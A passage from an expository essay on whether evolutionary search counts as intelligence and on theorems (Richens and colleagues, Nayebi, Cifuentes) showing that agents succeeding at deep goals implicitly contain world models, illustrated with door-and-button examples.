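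Raj estimates the cost of acquiring this information by evolution. Suppose an efficient learner needs C bits of information, and an evolving agent must get R bits right at once to make any progress. The agent tests all 2^R possibilities, keeps the best and goes on to the next R bits. The total cost is

> cost of evolution ≈ ½ × 2^R × (C/R) × cost of efficient learning.

The factor 2^R accounts for the difference between a smooth landscape and a needle landscape. Evolution takes C times the resources of efficient learning on a smooth landscape, where the agent can get one bit right at a time, and 2^(C−1) times the resources on a needle landscape, where all C bits have to be right at once.

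In Raj's example, a learner with 400 million bits of built-in information can learn in 25 years what an average person does. With R = 30 and a billion agents alive at once, he calculates that evolving such a learner takes about 170 million years. The estimate is highly sensitive to R, which Raj chose to match the number of agents. With R = 60, the process would require about 500 million times more resources in total. His principles are also hypotheses rather than theorems.

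Raj's view conflicts with Arjonilla and Kobayashi's less than it seems to. Raj agrees that evolutionary change can eventually learn any set of goals, even from zero knowledge, which is all the criterion requires. But if that is enough for intelligence, a process that types random codes forever is intelligent too. Arjonilla and Kobayashi's argument successfully defends evolution under the criterion, but gives no reason to call everything that meets the criterion intelligent.

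Natural evolution may not meet the criterion. Rudolph's algorithm has a fixed measure of fitness and always has a full population, whereas real populations can die out. If a population has a maximum size, and each generation has at least some small fixed chance that every member dies, the population is certain to go extinct eventually, which ends the search even if problems remain unsolved.

Evolution also doesn't select for the ability to solve problems that don't affect reproduction. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* describes a simulated world of about a million grid cells and 10,000 agents, where the agents received no explicit goals or rewards. They still evolved behaviours such as gathering resources from far away, helped by rich sensory inputs and a large, stable environment. These behaviours plausibly helped them survive, but an agent in such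 a world would gain nothing from opening a door to an empty room, which the criterion also counts as a problem.

### Conjecture instead of mutation

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that people can solve problems that evolution can't. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. He argues that people form theories by guessing, not by generalising from observations, and then use observations and arguments to find fault with their guesses.

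Evolution also combines variation with the removal of errors, but each of its steps has to be viable, because an organism must survive and reproduce to pass on its genes. A person, by contrast, can spend years on a theory that is useless until the last piece is in place. Suppose a new organ requires ten specific mutations and any smaller number of them is fatal. If each occurs about once in 100 million births, all ten occur together about once in 10^80 births. Intermediate stages that are merely useless are less of an obstacle, because a population can drift through them, as the string of bits does in the needle landscape.

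Deutsch bases his case for universality on computation. A person with enough paper can carry out any computation, so another kind of mind could surpass a human one only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with technology. He concludes that no explanation is permanently beyond human reach.

The philosopher Colin McGinn disagrees. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind *cognitively closed* to something if its ways of forming concepts can't lead to an understanding of that thing. Monkeys are presumably closed to the concept of an electron, but electrons are still real. McGinn argues that humans are similarly closed to whatever explains how brains produce consciousness. Introspection tells us about our experiences but not about the brain, and observing the brain tells us only about things in space. Neither seems to give us a concept that links experience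 to the brain.

Deutsch could answer that physicists have invented concepts, such as curved spacetime, that don't come directly from perception. McGinn could reply that these successes don't show that human imagination has no limits. The appeal to computers doesn't settle the question either, because being able to follow any set of instructions isn't the same as being able to understand what they achieve.

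The important difference for the criterion is whether the agent can check an answer. A patient person could write out every string of symbols in order, and would eventually write down the theory that McGinn thinks is out of reach. If a mechanical test could identify the right theory, the person could find it without understanding it. But if the test is whether the person understands the theory, cognitive closure would make the problem unsolvable for them. A theory of consciousness may well be a problem of the second kind, because it is hard to say what mechanical test would identify the right one.

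Even if Deutsch is right about induction, people still make inferences in the sense relevant here. Someone who accepts a theory because it has survived criticism, and then predicts an eclipse with it, is using past observations to form an expectation about a future one.

### When keeping what worked becomes inference

Genetic algorithms don't form explicit expectations, but they do use past results. Rudolph's super individual makes minimal use of them, since it only records the best string so far. It takes no part in breeding, so it doesn't affect what the algorithm tries next. His proof shows that this record is enough for convergence, so a process can find the best solution and keep it without inference.

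In *elitist selection*, by contrast, the best string also has offspring, so the algorithm tries more strings similar to those that have done well. This saves time if similar strings tend to have similar fitness, as in the smooth landscape, but wastes time if following higher fitness leads away from the solution. Rudolph notes that elitist selection may be better in some cases and worse in others. The algorithm behaves as if it had inferred something about strings it hasn't tried, even though it never calculates an expected fitness.

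One of Solis and Wets's methods also records the directions in which recent moves have succeeded and shifts its next draws that way. The shift fades after a series of failures. This seems to be a rudimentary form of learning.

Selection also has the same mathematical form as Bayes's rule. Suppose 10 percent of a population has twice the fitness of the rest. After one round of selection without mutation, the expected share of the fitter type is its old share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness, which is 0.1 × 2 / 1.1, or about 18 percent. Bayes's rule gives the same result for a hypothesis with a prior of 10 percent that makes the data twice as likely as its rival does. Watson (2016), in *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?*, reports computer models that link evolution to the principles of learning and intelligent problem solving.

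Selection isn't always inference, even though the two share a formula. If a flood kills most of the animals in a valley, those on the hill make up a larger share of the population afterwards, but their genes may carry no information about the next flood. Selection is more like learning when the same conditions recur and the animals that did well before do well again.

An agent that reuses an old solution relies on the same kind of stability. Yesterday's code opens the door only if nobody has changed the lock. The agent can try the old code without believing that the lock is unchanged, and resume its search if the door stays shut.

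## Whether an agent that can meet every goal must contain a model of its world

Many theorists have suspected that an agent needs a model of its world to succeed reliably, though an agent that retries an old code without predicting what the lock will do seems to manage without one. In 1970 Ashby, who built the homeostat, and Roger Conant published a "good-regulator theorem". *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) treats it as the classical statement of the idea that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view, that the world is its own best model and an agent can just react to it.

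Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, consider the 1970 theorem too weak to settle the question. It shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good regulator follows a fixed rule from states to actions, and that rule counts as the model even if it is "always press green". Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent does nearly as well as possible on a rich enough set of goals, an observer can calculate the probabilities that govern its environment from the agent's choices alone. *General agents contain world models* is a later version of the same paper.

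### Goals of growing depth

The environment is a Markov decision process, as in autonomous exploration, with finitely many states and at least two actions. It doesn't need a reset, but every state must be reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states must never change.

A simple goal requires one of a given set of states or actions to occur now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequence puts simple goals in order, and an agent meets a composite goal by completing any one of several sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. "Get to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher at the next step" has depth two.

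The agent receives a goal and follows a deterministic policy for it. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the same standard applied earlier to the collapsing bridge. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about the agent's inner workings or training.

### Reading a probability from the agent's choices

Suppose a stiff door opens on 30 percent of pushes and falls shut again afterwards. An observer who doesn't know this figure can get it from the agent as follows:

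1. Pick a number of pushes N, such as 10, and a threshold k, starting at 0.
2. Give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press a red button first and then push the door ten times with at most k openings, or press a green button first and then get more than k openings in ten pushes.
3. Note which button it presses. There is no need to wait for the pushes.
4. Raise k by one and pose the new goal from the same starting point, until the agent presses red for the first time.
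5. Divide that value of k by N to estimate the probability.

The agent can always get back to the door, but it can't influence how often the door opens. All it can do is commit itself to the likelier result. With ten pushes, the chances are as follows:

| k | At most k openings (red) | More than k openings (green) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | green |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | green |
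| 2 | 38% | 62% | green |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | red |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | red |

The best possible agent switches at k = 3, so the estimate is 3/10. (The published algorithm subtracts one half from k before dividing, which makes little difference when N is large.) Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives a complete model of the environment.

Each push adds two simple goals, one for getting to the door and pushing it and one for the result. The button adds one more, so N pushes make a goal of depth n = 2N + 1. Richens and colleagues prove that, for a true probability p,

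> error of the estimate ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With 100 pushes, the depth is 201, and for p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1 the error is at most 0.048. In fact, the agent must switch at exactly k = 30. The chance of at most 29 openings is 46 percent and the chance of more is 54 percent, so pressing red at k = 29 would give the agent only 86 percent of the best chance, less than the 90 percent required. At k = 30, the chances are 55 and 45 percent, so pressing green would also fall short. If δ were 0.5, the agent could switch anywhere from 28 to 32.

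Greater depth can make up for poor performance. An agent with δ = 0.9 may do only a tenth as well as the best policy, but if it does at least that well on goals with 900 pushes, the limit on the error is again 0.048.

But the agent doesn't have to know about rare events. If a door opens on one push in 1,000, the best choice with 100 pushes is to press red at k = 0, which gives an estimate of zero. The observer would then mistake the door for a painted one, even if it is the only way into some room.

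### Experiments with imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The table gives the average error of the extracted probabilities.

| Maximum depth setting | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
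|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing, but the extraction still worked well for agents that did well on average.

The agents in this test had explicit models, which they built from experience and used for planning. The extraction procedure used only the agents' choices, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model from those choices. The experiment doesn't test whether an agent without an explicit model must still contain a model.

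Most of the error that remains at great depth probably comes from the agents' own models. In 500 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about five times. If each combination has five equally likely results, probabilities estimated by counting those results would be off by about 0.13 on average. After 10,000 steps, or about 100 tries each, they would be off by about 0.03.

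*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a similar theorem for agents whose average shortfall over the test goals is small, even if they fail badly at a few. The agents may also choose at random. The upper bound on the average error shrinks to zero as the goals get deeper only if the average shortfall does too.

### Agents that care only about the next step

A *myopic* agent, one that is good only at goals it must reach immediately after its first action, does not need a model of its world. Suppose the goal is to be in the next room after one step, and the agent can push either of two doors. Its choice may reveal which door is more likely to open, but not how likely either door is to open, because it would make the same choice if the chances were 30 and 20 percent as if they were 90 and 80 percent.

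Richens and colleagues prove that a myopic agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect, can't be used to narrow down any transition probability. Their proof uses environments in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then equally good whatever the probabilities are, so any pattern of choices is consistent with any value from 0 to 1.

### What the test goals require

An agent can meet the universal problem-solving criterion by blind search without contradicting the theorem. The criterion requires the agent to solve each problem once, at any time, whereas the theorem is about an agent that can take on any deep goal on demand and do nearly as well as possible at the first attempt. An agent choosing between the buttons gets only one try, so if it presses the wrong one, it can't go back and press the other.

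The ability to act on demand does not by itself require a model. For goals of the form "reach this state eventually", the random wanderer has a δ of zero, although its choices carry no information about the environment. The evidence for a model comes from goals that amount to bets on how the environment behaves, so it is less surprising that an agent has to predict well to meet them.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that after the first choice, an agent can move entirely at random and still have the best possible chance of success, because with no time limit it will get back to the door often enough. He suggests that the result might fail if slow success counted for less.

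His theorem also covers agents that can't see which state they are in. In a building where all the rooms look the same, the agent can still press the right button if its policy reflects how often the door opens. It may meet the goal without knowing that it has, because the goal refers to the actual rooms. If goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in this building could be perfect without knowing anything about the probabilities.

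Cifuentes's proof works for agents that choose at random only if their δ is below one half. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between red and green always has at least half the best possible chance of meeting its goal, but its choices give no information about its world.

For deterministic agents, Cifuentes also finds simpler test goals, each with only two sequences. In one, the agent chooses between the door opening on one push and staying shut on several pushes in a row. If p = 0.3, the door has a 34 percent chance of staying shut three times and a 24 percent chance of staying shut four times. The best agent therefore prefers three failures to one opening, but prefers one opening to four failures. From these two choices, one can infer that p is between about 0.276 and 0.318.

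In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) find the original goals unnatural and ask how much information an optimal policy for a single reward function gives about the environment. They assume that all environments are equally likely beforehand and that the policy depends only on the current state. Under these assumptions, the information in bits equals the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. Almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy, and by symmetry each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments, so knowing the optimal policy narrows the environment to one of those shares.

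With 20 states and five actions, a policy that picks one action in each state contains at most about 46 bits of information. A full description of the environment needs 1,900 independent probabilities. An observer who saw the best policy for each of 20 rewards, one for being in each state, would get at most about 930 bits, or about half a bit per probability. An agent that can get to any state quickly is closer to this case than to the one Richens and colleagues study, so it may need only a rough and partial model.

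### Whether the agent makes inferences

The theorem doesn't depend on where the policy came from, although Richens and colleagues write that their agent "must have learned" a model. A designer who knows that the door opens on 30 percent of pushes could write down the right button for every k. The observer would extract an accurate model from an agent that follows this list, even if the agent has never made an inference.

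Richens and colleagues suggest that evolution could have favoured world models in animals that had to succeed at such tasks without repeated attempts, for example because failure meant death. Some of the information could be inborn in that case too.

The argument for inference is much stronger if a single policy has to succeed in every environment in a class, without the agent being told which one it is in. Suppose the door opens on 30 percent of pushes in one building and 60 percent in another that looks the same. With 100 pushes and k = 45, the right button is red in the first building and green in the second, so no fixed choice is good in both. But an agent that has already pushed the door many times can do well if it presses red after seeing few openings and green after seeing many. Its past observations then determine its bets about future ones, which is inference, at least as far as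 its behaviour goes.

Nayebi proves a related result about memory. Suppose two corridors look identical, but the door at the end is usually open if the agent came by the lift and usually locked if it came by the stairs. An agent that doesn't remember how it came must bet the same way on both doors, so it can't do well on both. Nayebi adds that an agent need not keep track of differences that its goals never test.

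An agent can need still more knowledge when its environment changes. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must learn an approximate causal model to keep doing well under a large set of changes to its environment. Suppose a lamp lights and a bell rings together whenever someone presses a switch. An agent can plan well without knowing whether the lamp sets off the bell or the reverse, but if someone removes the lamp, the agent needs to know this to predict whether the bell will still ring.

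### The lookup table

The same behaviour can come from very different internal workings. An agent could choose every action by looking it up in a giant table that covers every goal and history. It would make the same choices as an agent that predicts and plans, and an observer would extract the same model from both. This objection is part of what Harwood and colleagues call the "agent-like structure problem", which includes the question of whether good performance requires a world model inside the agent. They make no claim about what form such a model takes. Richens and colleagues likewise say that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan.

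The usual reply is that such a table is too big to exist. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling*, an online essay, accepts that an infinite table is imaginable but argues that memory limits rule it out in practice. With two possible observations and two possible actions per cycle, there are about 10^60 histories of 100 cycles, and the table needs a row for each of them under every goal. The number of goals grows even faster with depth. A finite table also has no rows for situations that its maker didn't foresee.

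This reply works if the agent has to meet all deep goals, but not if it only has to meet the goals that the extraction procedure uses. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 100 pushes and 100 thresholds for each combination, a table of first choices has 200,000 one-bit entries, or 25 kilobytes. An agent that looks up its first button in this table and then acts at random does as well as possible on every one of these goals.

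Yet it is hard to say that this small table lacks a model. Its entries for the stiff door are 30 greens followed by 70 reds, which encode the number 0.30. The agent contains this information but cannot use it for anything else, such as finding a short route. So the policy does contain the model, as the theorem states, but the objection is also correct that this explains little about how the agent works.

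Limits on memory also don't guarantee that a program will keep its predictions and its planning in separate parts, even though a short program has to exploit regularities in the world. For example, it could store only a plan and repeatedly improve it by testing it against newly generated guesses about the world, discarding each guess after use. Its memory would contain no lasting model, though someone could still infer one from its choices between red and green.
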